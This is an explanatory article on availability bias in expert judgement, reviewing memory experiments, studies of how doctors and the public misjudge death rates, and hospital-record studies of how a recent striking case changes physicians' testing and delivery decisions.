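# Availability bias in expert judgement and whether asking about subgroups and individual cases reduces it

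## What availability bias is and what a bottom-up question asks

Availability bias is an error in judging how common or likely something is. People often judge this by recalling examples, and they go wrong when some kinds of example are easier to recall than their frequency warrants. A doctor estimating how many headache patients have a brain tumour will probably remember every patient who had one, but hardly any of the hundreds who got better with a painkiller. The estimate will then be too high.

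Availability bias comes from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind, or by how many do. The shortcut usually gives a good enough answer. Experts have as much reason to use it as anyone else, because people tend to consult them when good records are missing, for instance on how often a new part will fail or how many hours a project will take.

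An interviewer may be able to reduce availability bias by asking the expert about subgroups, factors that multiply to give the whole quantity, or single cases, and then working out the total from the answers, instead of asking for the total directly. Whether this should work depends on which memories the expert recalls in response to the new questions.

### A short cut that usually works

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) starts from the long-known fact that repetition strengthens associations in memory. People recall members of large classes better and faster than members of small ones. They can therefore use ease of recall to judge how large a class is, as when someone guesses the local divorce rate by thinking of divorces among acquaintances. In two of the paper's ten studies, participants had seven seconds to guess how many items they could produce in two minutes, either words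 built from nine letters or members of a category such as flowers or Russian novelists. Across the problems, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 and 0.93 with the average numbers people produced. People can apparently estimate how much they would recall without first recalling it.

What people recall also matches reality fairly well, at least for events among people they know. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, counted the cases of various deaths and diseases that people could remember among their family, friends and acquaintances, and compared the counts with German statistics. The correlation was 0.87 for a mixed set of causes of death, 0.72 for types of cancer and 0.66 for infections. These counts pool the memories of a whole group, though, and one person's acquaintances are a much smaller sample.

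The shortcut fails when something other than frequency makes a case memorable. Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Nineteen names belonged to very famous people of one sex (Richard Nixon, Elizabeth Taylor) and twenty to less famous people of the other sex. The famous names were men's on some of the four lists and women's on the others. Some participants wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 judged whether the list had held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. The participants had answered an advertisement in a Stanford student newspaper and had no special expertise, and they made a comparison instead of estimating a number. However, the correct answer was known exactly, which is rare in this field.

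The experiment alone shows that recall and judgement lean the same way, but not whether recall drives the judgement. Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, tested this by making the ordinary names easier to remember. They showed 95 Toronto undergraduates two lists in which famous people of one sex made up 57% of the names and the rest came from the telephone directory. On the plain list, students recalled 40% of the famous names and 7% of the ordinary ones, and they estimated that the famous sex made up 64% of the list. On the other list, each ordinary name appeared three times. Recall of ordinary names rose to 28%, and the estimate fell to 56%, close to the true 57%, even though the researchers had told students to count each name only once. In a later experiment, the researchers left the ordinary names on the screen for longer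 and alternated the colours, and both recall and estimates changed again.

This result is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct experts, because people's estimates improved when they were helped to remember the dull cases. But it doesn't test whether bottom-up questions work. Lewandowsky and Smith changed what people saw, whereas an interviewer can only change what people hear afterwards, when their memories of the cases are already fixed.

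Textbooks usually cite a different study from the 1973 paper, one whose explanation is less secure. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V occur more often at the start of English words or in third place. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose the start for most of the letters, supposedly because words are easier to find by their first letter. The finding has been replicated. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a successful repetition from 2016 with about 2,900 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation. But Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, pointed out, following an earlier critique, that all five letters are exceptions among consonants. Twelve of the twenty consonants are more common at the start,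 so someone who knew only that would make the same mistakes without searching memory for words. When Sedlmeier and his colleagues tested a wider set of letters in German, people's judgements mostly followed the true proportions. This objection doesn't apply to the name lists, because nobody could have known in advance what was on them.

### The cases an expert meets and the cases an expert recalls

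In the name experiments, everyone heard the whole list, so errors in their estimates could not come from having heard only part of it. Working experts may see only some of the relevant cases. A surgeon in a referral hospital sees the patients whom other doctors could not treat, and an accident investigator sees only the machines that failed. Even with perfect memory, either of them would misjudge the overall rate from these cases. This error, called exposure bias, comes from having seen an unrepresentative set of cases. Availability bias is a further error that arises when the person recalls some of those cases more readily than others.

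Researchers have often failed to separate bias in memory from bias in the information people encounter. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell complain in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches* that countless experiments on the availability heuristic contain little evidence about memory retrieval itself. Newspapers report murders more often than suicides, for example, so a reader who remembered every article equally well would still think murder was more common. The same explanation could apply to the studies of judged death rates that made the heuristic famous. Fiedler and his colleagues recommend recording the sample of information each person encountered. Researchers can then check whether a distortion was already in that sample or appears only in the judgement, which would mean it arose in the person's mind.

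A skewed sample does not always produce a skewed judgement. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed data from the United States, Germany and Switzerland and found that the media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries. Across the three datasets combined, people's estimates did not show this distortion, and the cases they knew of from their own circle predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur suggests that people discount samples they have reason to distrust. Doctors may find it harder to discount their own patients than newspapers, because they have every reason to regard those patients as good evidence.

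Limited exposure can also lead experts to underestimate a risk. If 2% of patients with some complaint have a serious disease, a doctor who has seen thirty such patients has a 55% chance of having seen no case of the disease. Such gaps arise by chance in small samples, but a doctor who goes by experience will conclude that the disease almost never happens.

The distinction matters because an interviewer can only help experts recall cases they have encountered. No question can make an expert recall patients who went to a different hospital. Correcting exposure bias requires outside information, especially the base rate, which is how common something is in the whole population.

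### How missing ordinary cases distort a prior

Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the danger for experts with a thought experiment, without data. A patient complains of being tired of life, and a clinician wonders whether the patient will attempt suicide. The clinician thinks back over past patients and remembers those who attempted suicide, nearly all of whom were severely depressed. The clinician therefore concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. The remembered cases are accurate, but the clinician fails to recall the much larger number of depressed patients who never attempted suicide, because their cases were less memorable.

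The size of the error is easy to work out if people estimate from the cases they recall. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) builds a formal model on that assumption. In the model, a person searches memory once for each possibility, counts the successful recalls, and reports each possibility's share of the total as its probability.

Suppose an expert has met some striking cases and some ordinary ones. Call the share of each kind that comes to mind its recall rate. The number of striking cases in the expert's mind is the number met times their recall rate, and the same goes for ordinary cases. Dividing one by the other gives

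recalled odds = true odds × (recall rate of striking cases ÷ recall rate of ordinary cases)

Odds here means the number of striking cases for each ordinary case. If the expert recalls both kinds at the same rate, the bracket equals one and the estimate is right, however few cases the expert remembers.

In an invented example, a doctor has seen 1,000 patients with a certain complaint, and 20 of them (2%) had a serious disease. The doctor recalls half of the serious cases, which is 10, and 5% of the 980 ordinary ones, which is 49. Serious cases therefore make up 10 of the 59 recalled, or 17%. The doctor is ten times as likely to recall a serious case as an ordinary one, so the odds of serious disease estimated from memory are ten times too high.

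That 17% then serves as the doctor's prior, the probability a person holds before seeing the evidence at hand. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine a prior with new evidence is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the disease is serious than if it is not. Suppose a new patient has a test result that is five times more likely if the disease is serious. Starting from the true 2%, the odds go from 20 against 980 to 100 against 980, and the probability rises to about 9%. Starting from the recalled 17%, the odds go from 10 against 49 to 50 against 49, and the probability rises to about 50%. Two doctors who both read the result correctly could therefore act differently, since the one who started from 2% would probably order another test, while the one who started from 17% might start treatment.

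Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, so a tenfold error in the starting odds makes the final odds ten times too high. Uneven recall has the same effect as an extra test result, and in this example it counts for twice as much as the real one. Exposure bias would multiply the odds again. If serious cases were four times likelier than ordinary ones to reach this doctor's clinic, the doctor's estimate would be about 7.5% even with perfect recall, compared with a true figure of 2% for the whole population. Adding uneven recall would raise the estimate to 45%.

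The calculation assumes that the doctor uses the prior, which may not be true. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some participants believed that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the numbers were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the two conditions should have differed by a factor of 5.44, but the answers were essentially the same. When a sketch contained no useful information, people in both conditions put the probability that the person was an engineer at one half. A doctor who ignored the prior in this way would start from even odds and reach 83% after the test. This error, called base-rate neglect, is separate from availability bias, and better recall would not correct it.

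The formula is also more reliable for the direction of an error than for its size. On Lewandowsky and Smith's plain list, 57% of the names were famous. Famous names made up 85% of what students recalled, but the students estimated their share of the list at 64%. The estimate moved in the predicted direction, but only about a quarter of the way from the true share to the recalled share. People seem to mix what they recall with something else, perhaps a general impression of how often things occur. Hertwig and colleagues tested a rival account, in which people register frequencies more or less correctly and then shift their answers towards the middle. It predicted judgements about as well as the number of recalled cases did. On that account, people overestimate rare things because they are rare, so a high estimate for a rare disease does not by itself prove availability bias. An expert who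 half remembers a published rate will presumably also stray less far than the formula predicts.

### Three forms of bottom-up question

A direct question asks for the whole quantity, such as the share of patients with a given complaint who have a serious disease. A bottom-up question asks about parts or cases, and somebody then combines the answers to estimate the whole. Bottom-up questions come in three forms.

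- A subgroup question splits the whole into classes whose estimates are added. The doctor says how many patients had migraine, how many had a sinus infection, how many had a tumour, and so on through the list.
- A factor question splits the quantity into components whose estimates are multiplied. To get the number of tumours found in a year, the doctor estimates the number of patients, the share who go for a scan, and the share of scans that show a tumour.
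- A case-by-case question has the doctor list single cases or reason through the details of each, for instance by going back over the last thirty patients and saying what each one had.

By the recall formula, a bottom-up question can reduce availability bias only if it raises recall of ordinary cases by a larger proportion than recall of striking ones, because the two recall rates affect the estimate only through their ratio. Suppose the doctor in the invented example answers such a question and now recalls 60% of the serious cases, up from 50%, and 20% of the ordinary ones, up from 5%. The estimate drops from 17% to about 6%. If the question instead mainly brings serious cases to mind, so that the doctor recalls 90% of them and still only 5% of the ordinary ones, the estimate rises to about 27%.

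| Recall in the invented example | Serious cases recalled (of 20) | Ordinary cases recalled (of 980) | Estimated share | After the test result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 20 | 980 | 2% | 9% |
| Direct question (50% and 5%) | 10 | 49 | 17% | about 50% |
| Bottom-up question that helps (60% and 20%) | 12 | 196 | 6% | 23% |
| Bottom-up question that harms (90% and 5%) | 18 | 49 | 27% | 65% |

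In the harmful case, the doctor thinks harder and remembers more patients than before, 67 instead of 59, but ends up further from the truth. Effort and detail therefore don't show whether a bottom-up question has worked. The correction can also overshoot. When Lewandowsky and Smith repeated each ordinary name five times on a list split evenly between the sexes, the estimate for the sex with the famous names fell to 47%, below the true 50%.

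A subgroup question reminds people of cases by naming the classes they belong to. In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, people overestimate a rare event when it is named and neglect it when it is only part of a broad category. In their example, the model predicts a lower estimate for death by flood when the interviewer replaces the alternative "causes other than flood" with "natural causes" and "non-natural causes other than flood", because the narrower labels remind people of cases that the broad one did not. Support theory, an earlier psychological account, makes a similar prediction. Whether an estimate rises or falls therefore depends on which side the interviewer splits. A list of common harmless illnesses should lower the doctor's estimate of serious disease, and a list of rare tumours should raise it.

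With a case-by-case question, the choice of cases matters most. If the doctor picks them, the striking patients will come first, and the answers may only reproduce the bias. Using thirty consecutive patients from the appointment book would be far safer, because it includes ordinary patients whether or not they are memorable. Factor questions fit the formula least well. They can avoid memories of the final event altogether. For example, a doctor may know the number of scans per week from the clinic's schedule. But if the doctor has to guess a factor from remembered cases, the same bias can affect that guess, and multiplication carries it into the total.

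One line of research suggests that long lists could backfire. In experiments on the ease-of-retrieval effect, people who had to give twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who gave six, supposedly because the last few examples were so hard to think of. An expert who judged by that feeling of difficulty might struggle to name thirty ordinary patients and decide that ordinary patients are rare. The effect is now in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the habit of publishing mainly positive results, can account for all 200 significant findings in its favour, and that the only registered replication offers no support. A more sympathetic review, *Experiential and contextual heuristics in frequency judgement*, concludes that people rely on the feeling of ease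 only when they have little motivation to think and no reason to question it, and otherwise go by what they recalled. Hertwig and colleagues found that the number of cases recalled predicted people's choices better than a measure of ease did. To be safe, an interviewer can add up the listed cases separately instead of asking the expert for an overall impression.

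## Doctors judging how often diseases kill

Death rates make a good test of expert judgement because official statistics give the true answers and doctors have seen many of the diseases in their own patients. In the 1970s, psychologists began by testing students and other members of the public, who had no such experience. They found very large errors, which they attributed to availability. A later study tested whether physicians err in the same way. Throughout this research, unbiased but noisy memory is a competing explanation, because it would also lead people to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

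### How the public misjudges causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, took 41 causes of death from American statistics. The causes ranged from smallpox, which killed nobody, to heart disease, which killed 738,000 people a year. Some were totals, such as all accidents. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group with well-informed members, compared 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they judged which cause killed more people and how many times more.

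The students picked the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were much worse at estimating how many times as deadly one cause was as the other. Dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller gives an error ratio, which averaged 22.5 for the typical student and 17.6 for the typical League member. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of students thought strokes killed more, and the students' average answer was that accidents were 25 times as deadly as strokes.

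Another 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The estimates below are the first group's geometric means, which a few extreme guesses don't change much.

| Cause of death | True deaths a year | Average estimate |
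| --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The switch from overestimating to underestimating came at about 800 deaths a year in this group and about 250 in the electrocution group. Hakes and Viscusi (2004), in *Dead Reckoning*, found the same pattern in almost 500 people, with the switch at 1,500 deaths a year. The pattern is well established, but the switching point depends on who answers and what they hear beforehand.

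Lichtenstein and colleagues also found a second kind of error by drawing a curve through the average estimates and looking for causes of death that lay far from it. The estimate for homicide was twice what the curve gave for a cause of that frequency, and the estimate for diabetes was a third. The students still put homicide at less than half the true number, although later writers often report that people overestimate it. Their estimate was high only compared with their estimates for other common causes, which were even further below the true numbers.

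Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that availability could explain both errors. For the second, they pointed to vivid and well-publicised deaths. Over 184 days, their local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause, and it never mentioned a death from diabetes. Causes with more deaths reported in the newspaper tended to lie above the curve, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups. However, this evidence fits exposure bias just as well.

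They suggested that the first error arises because people recall about as many deaths from rare causes as from common ones, and so give them similar estimates. They took this assumption from an experiment with word lists. It seems too strong for causes of death, because the number of cases people recalled in Hertwig and colleagues' study closely followed the true frequencies. A weaker version could still be right if recall rises with true frequency, but too slowly.

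The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that people dislike writing very large numbers, because students who compared how often words appear in print readily gave large ratios. Anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting too little, probably had some effect. The group that heard the figure of 50,000 gave higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes.

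Warning people about availability did not help. Thirty students read that memorable and publicised deaths tend to seem too common, and then judged 31 of the pairs. They came closest to the truth on 10 pairs, an unwarned group on 12, and the original students on 9. Another 29 students saw earlier answers that were badly wrong, read how publicity and memory might have caused the mistakes, and tried to correct them. On average, 54% of them improved on the earlier answer to a pair, compared with 52% of students who got no such explanation. Hertwig and colleagues paid half of their participants according to accuracy, but they did no better than the rest.

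Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that researchers might have to change the question instead. They mentioned two bottom-up methods that had shown promise elsewhere: asking people for specific examples of each class before they estimate its size, and splitting a total into factors that people know more about. They tested neither method on causes of death.

### Physicians and insurance underwriters

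Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risk of dying from various diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate but still systematically overestimated the risks, and their errors followed a different pattern from the students'.

Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues examined whether these errors came from what people had read and whom they had met. In both groups, people who had encountered a disease more often gave higher estimates of its risk. Availability bias would produce this pattern if patients with the disease stick in a doctor's mind, but so would exposure bias if the doctor simply sees an unusual number of them. The researchers leaned towards exposure bias, suggesting that experts and other people think in similar ways but make different errors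 because they have been exposed to different risks.

A third possibility is that doctors who often see a disease conclude that it kills many people, even though most of the patients they encountered presumably survived. Remembering those patients better would not correct this error unless the doctors also remembered what happened to them.

Physicians also gave higher estimates for diseases that medical journals covered heavily, even after the researchers adjusted for how many people each disease killed. The researchers then used path analysis, which estimates several possible causal routes together so that one factor's influence isn't attributed to another. The effect of journals was now too weak to rule out chance, while the effect of encounters remained. Journals probably publish more about diseases that doctors often treat, so the first analysis may have attributed the effect of treating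 patients to reading journals. The study had too few physicians to show that journals have no influence, but it gives a reason to distrust any simple correlation between coverage and judgement, including the one with newspapers in 1978.

*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared insurance underwriters, who judge risks for a living, with university students on life-threatening events. An earlier study had found that experts came closer than lay people to the true death rates, but it had used just 15 experts from mixed fields. Wright and colleagues wanted a larger group from one profession, doing a task close to its normal work. The underwriters beat the students on a number of measures, but only slightly. Both groups overestimated how likely people in general are to die from a condition and how likely someone who has the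 condition is to die of it. Both groups ranked the conditions well but underestimated the ratio when they compared two of them.

Despite their training, the underwriters therefore shared the public's difficulty in judging the size of death rates. This shows that expertise gives limited protection, but not that availability caused the difficulty, because the study compared groups of people rather than memorable and forgettable conditions.

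Even the physicians' clear lead over the undergraduates is hard to attribute to medical experience alone. Physicians are older and have much more education, and Hakes and Viscusi found that better-educated people tend to have more accurate beliefs about causes of death. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine comparisons of experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately. In the more recent studies, as here, social and demographic differences between the groups could have explained the results.

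Experts may misjudge probabilities partly because they seldom find out how wrong they were. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often judge probabilities poorly when they lack relevant data or do not learn how things turned out. A physician usually learns what happens to a patient, at least for a while, but has little reason to compare a guess about national deaths with the national figure.

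### Errors that a noisy memory would produce

Regression toward the mean is the main alternative to availability as an explanation for why people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Suppose people know roughly how common each cause is, but their estimates contain some random error. If the estimates and the true figures are scaled to have the same average and spread, a cause whose true figure is x above the average has an expected estimate only ρx above it, where ρ is the correlation between the estimates and the true figures.

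With a correlation of 0.8, the expected estimate for a cause 2 units from the average is only 1.6 units from it in the same direction, so it is too low for causes above the average and too high for causes below it. This familiar pattern appears even though nobody finds rare deaths easier to remember.

The same arithmetic works in the other direction, which gives a test. Causes that people estimated at 2 units above the average should have true figures only 1.6 units above it. When causes are grouped by estimate in this way, people appear to overestimate common causes and underestimate rare ones. Hertwig and colleagues plotted one set of German estimates both ways, and the pattern did reverse, but not perfectly symmetrically, so random error probably did not explain everything. Some people may have avoided very high numbers. Others may have sensibly allowed for a poor memory by moving their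 estimates towards the average for diseases of that kind, which can reduce the expected error when someone is unsure about one disease.

This is a serious problem for reading the high estimates for botulism and the low ones for heart disease in 1978 as signs of availability. It doesn't apply to the errors around the curve, though. Random errors should mostly cancel out in an average over many people, but the two groups of students in 1978 deviated from their curves in the same direction on the same causes, with a correlation of 0.91. These errors therefore had a systematic cause, which could have been uneven recall or the newspapers and acquaintances the students had in common.

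Regression towards the average also doesn't easily explain the physicians' estimates if they overestimated common diseases as well as rare ones, because it should lower the estimates for common diseases. A different statistical effect might help explain the overestimates. A guess about a disease that kills one person a year can be too high by thousands but too low by only one, so large errors on very rare diseases are nearly always overestimates.

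### Recalled cases against regressed frequencies

Hertwig and colleagues tested availability directly against regression. They asked students in Berlin which of two risks was more common, drawing the risks from the 1978 causes of death, types of cancer, and infectious diseases. They then compared the students' choices with the predictions of four mechanisms.

- Availability by recall: people count the cases they can remember among family, friends and acquaintances, and choose the risk with more cases.
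- Fluency: people choose the risk whose name comes to them more easily. The researchers measured this first by how often German newspapers used the name, and later by how quickly each student recognised it.
- Regressed frequency: people know the true figures, but each one has moved 10% of the way towards the average of the set. In a set with an average of 3,000, a risk with 1,000 cases would seem to have 1,200.
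- Risk category: people know only that diseases kill more than accidents, and accidents more than natural hazards, so they judge each risk by the average for its type.

The researchers were interested in lay judgement, so they calculated the 10% figure for the undergraduates in the 1983 study and not for the physicians. Their method also converted each estimate into a share of the total. This removes any general tendency to overestimate, so the method could not have accounted for that tendency in the physicians.

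Availability by recall and regressed frequency predicted people's choices almost equally well. Over 736 pairs, the root mean square error in the predicted share of people choosing a risk was 19.8 percentage points for availability by recall and 20.5 for regressed frequency, compared with 26.6 for fluency and 29.2 for risk category. The first two tied again when other questions asked for absolute numbers.

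Recall and regressed frequency differed more on the pairs that people got wrong. Regressed frequency keeps the true order of the risks, so it can never predict that most people will choose the rarer one. Most people did so in 199 pairs, and recall correctly predicted 162 of these. Recall also predicted that most people would be wrong in 74 pairs where most were right. Still, the 199 pairs are the best evidence in the study that people judge from remembered cases.

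Which mechanism best matched students' judgements also depended on the type of disease. In a second study, the researchers looked at pairs for which the mechanisms made different predictions and asked which one best matched each student. For cancers, recall best matched 22 of the 31 students they could classify, and regressed frequency matched 2. For infections, regressed frequency best matched 17 of 26, and recall matched 5. Many students did not know anyone with the diseases, and across both sets recall gave a prediction for only 24% of pairs. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people switch methods, and use a general sense of frequency when they can't recall a case. If so, doctors may rely on recalled cases more than students do because they have more of them, but the study included no doctors.

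These results support the availability heuristic more than availability bias. Someone who counts remembered cases can choose the wrong disease just because their small circle of acquaintances happened to include more people with it. Hertwig and colleagues argue that deaths among family and friends are rare and upsetting enough that people will remember them whatever the cause.

Pachur later checked that argument. Across the American, German and Swiss data, people did not recall proportionally more dramatic deaths than undramatic ones from their own circles. They seem to have based their judgements partly on the cases they recalled, but the availability heuristic does little harm when recall is fairly even.

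The 1978 estimates did show the bias towards dramatic deaths. Pachur calculated that those data were about eight times as likely if drama affected people's estimates as if it did not. The German and Swiss data were each nearly five times as likely if drama had no effect. Across all eleven available datasets, the result was inconclusive, with at most a small effect. However, the analysis compared how causes were ranked, so it could miss overestimates and underestimates that left the order unchanged.

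Fear may also raise an estimate independently of memory. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, tested availability against the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how bad it makes them feel. In two studies with students, they measured judged frequency, the value placed on saving a life, and perceived risk. Pachur and colleagues also found evidence that people combine the two heuristics, either by using one after the other or by blending them. A doctor's high estimate for a dreaded disease could therefore come partly from dread. If so, a question that helped the doctor remember more ordinary patients would correct only the part that came from memory.

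## How a recent patient changes a doctor's next judgement

The physicians and underwriters discussed so far judged how deadly diseases are across a whole population. At work, doctors more often judge one patient at a time, and the case they recall most easily may be one from last week. Some researchers have asked doctors to estimate probabilities and compared the estimates with test results. Others have searched hospital records for changes in what doctors did after a striking case. The records provide far larger samples but don't show what the doctors believed.

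### The chance of a bloodstream infection

Poses and Anthony (1991), in *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia*, followed 227 university hospital inpatients who each had a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The house officers (junior hospital doctors) who ordered the cultures estimated the probability that each one would be positive, and the laboratory later reported whether it was.

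The doctors overestimated the probability for most of their patients. They were also only moderately good at distinguishing patients with positive cultures from those with negative ones. In a random pair with one of each, the patient with the positive culture had the higher estimate about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The doctors also described their recent experiences with bloodstream infections. Poses and Anthony found that two measures of these recollections were linked to the estimates, even after adjusting for clinical signs and how ill the patients were. They concluded that the availability heuristic had influenced the doctors. These infections do not come in epidemics, so a run of cases on a ward is usually due to chance, but a doctor who remembers the run may mistake it for a trend.

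Doctors also erred in the other direction, tending to give lower estimates the more likely a patient was to die if infected. Poses and Anthony call this wishful thinking. The affect heuristic predicts the opposite, since dread should raise an estimate. A doctor's stated probability may therefore contain several errors that partly cancel, and a question that removed only one of them could make the estimate worse.

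The link between recalled cases and higher estimates has at least two other possible explanations. A doctor who already suspects an infection may find earlier infections easier to remember, in which case the estimate influences the recall. A doctor on a ward with many infections would also have both more cases to remember and a good reason to give higher estimates.

### More tests after a lung clot

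*The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) avoided the first of these problems by using the dates of actual cases instead of doctors' recollections. Ly studied pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lungs that can kill and often causes shortness of breath. The records covered 416,720 visits for shortness of breath between 2011 and 2018, to 7,370 emergency physicians at 104 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Physicians tested for an embolism in 9.0% of these visits, using a D-dimer blood test, a chest CT scan, or both, and diagnosed one in 1.2% of visits.

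Ly compared how often each physician tested for embolism before and after seeing a patient who had one, in ten-day steps from 60 days before to 60 days after. In the first ten days after the diagnosis, the testing rate for later patients was 1.38 percentage points higher than in the ten days before it (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34). That is a rise of about 15%, or one extra test for every 72 patients with shortness of breath.

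Comparing physicians with themselves removes lasting differences between cautious and relaxed doctors. Ly also adjusted for the patients' age, sex, pulse, oxygen level, earlier clots, recent surgery, cancer and several chronic diseases, and for the time of year. Ly then checked several remaining explanations.

- Riskier patients might have started to arrive. The measured characteristics of the patients did not change significantly after the diagnosis.
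- Any serious chest case might make a doctor more cautious. Ly found no significant change in embolism testing after a patient with a collapsed lung.
- The doctor might have started ordering more tests of every kind. Thyroid tests and hand X-rays did not become significantly more common after an embolism.
- The doctor might fear a lawsuit. Patients cannot sue these physicians personally for malpractice, so this motive should be weaker than elsewhere.

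If doctors found an embolism because they had begun to test more, rather than the other way round, testing should have been rising before the diagnosis. Ly found no significant sign of that. The records left out much of what patients told the doctor and what the doctor found on examination, and included only four of the seven items in the Wells score, a standard checklist for judging the risk of an embolism. But to explain the result, an unrecorded factor would have to change just when the doctor happened to diagnose an embolism.

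The duration of the effect is less clear than most accounts suggest, but testing seems to have stayed somewhat higher for more than ten days. Morgenstern (2022), in *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine*, writes that testing returned to its usual level after ten days. Ly found no statistically significant increase in any later ten-day period, but the confidence intervals for those periods were wide enough to include the original 1.38 points. Over the whole 60 days after the diagnosis, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before, with a confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.28. If the entire rise had occurred in the first ten days and visits were evenly spread, the average increase over 60 days would have been only about a quarter of a point. This calculation is rough because the two comparisons use different baselines.

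### Switching the method of delivery

Obstetricians also seem to react to their last patient. The health economist Manasvini Singh (2021) analysed 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two academic hospitals over 21 years. UMass Amherst, where Singh worked, gives the results as ranges because they varied with the statistical model. After a caesarean with complications, the physician's next patient was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver vaginally. After a vaginal delivery with complications, the next patient was 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to have a caesarean. The lowest figure is close to zero, and even the highest would change the delivery method for only about one patient in forty.

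Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary published with Singh's paper, point out that complications led to switching only if they occurred in the very last delivery, not two, three or four patients earlier. The switching was slightly stronger when the next delivery came less than 20 hours later, and it disappeared when the gap was more than 72 hours. Switching also increased with the number and severity of complications.

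Li and Colby suggest availability as one cause, because a recent and upsetting complication is easy to remember. However, Singh's result could also come from win-stay/lose-shift, which means repeating whatever worked last time and changing whatever failed. Someone can follow this rule without estimating any probability. Doctors apparently often avoid a treatment that has just gone badly. Ly cites research in which physicians prescribed blood thinners to fewer patients after one of their patients bled while taking them.

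*Path Dependency in Physician Decisions* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse pattern among emergency physicians, whose treatment choice for one patient was positively correlated with their choice for the previous patient. The correlation was stronger when the two patients were alike, when the current case was uncertain, and when the physician was tired or less experienced. The paper explains this with a model of memory and attention. Only Singh's study starts from a bad outcome, which may be why its physicians switched.

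### Whether the doctors were learning

It can be reasonable for a doctor to change their behaviour after a recent case, because each new patient is evidence about how common a disease is. Bayes' rule gives the right amount to learn from each case, so one can work out what an ideal learner would do after seeing one more embolism.

Suppose a doctor believes that 1.2% of patients with shortness of breath have an embolism, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from *n* earlier patients. One more patient with an embolism adds one to the number of embolisms and one to the number of patients, so

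new estimate = (0.012 × *n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The result depends heavily on *n*.

| Number of patients the belief is worth | Estimate before | Estimate after one more embolism | Relative rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 144% |
| 550 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The first row is close to the average number of visits per physician in Ly's data, 56.5. A doctor who relied on those patients alone should more than double the estimate after one more embolism. Doctors also draw on their training, earlier jobs and published rates, so their beliefs should carry the weight of many more patients than that. Still, a 15% rise would be reasonable for a doctor whose belief carried the weight of about 550 patients, which is not absurd. The size of the reaction therefore can't show that the doctors were biased, especially since Ly measured testing, not estimates.

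The timing gives a better test. An ideal learner also lowers the estimate slightly after each patient without an embolism. By the formula, the estimate returns to 1.2% after about 82 such patients in a row, whatever the value of *n*. The physicians in Ly's data saw an average of about 23 patients with shortness of breath a year, so this would take more than three and a half years. Even a doctor who saw ten times as many would need over four months. If the extra testing ended after ten days, it ended far too soon for this kind of learning.

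Morgenstern argues that doctors who had learned something would have kept testing more, so the brief rise must be availability bias. The reasoning is sound if the rise was brief, but Ly's data don't show whether it was. A reader of Morgenstern's article raised a different objection, that a case may remind doctors of a disease they had been neglecting. They would then raise their estimates to the right level before slipping back into old habits, and their error would be forgetting the disease again.

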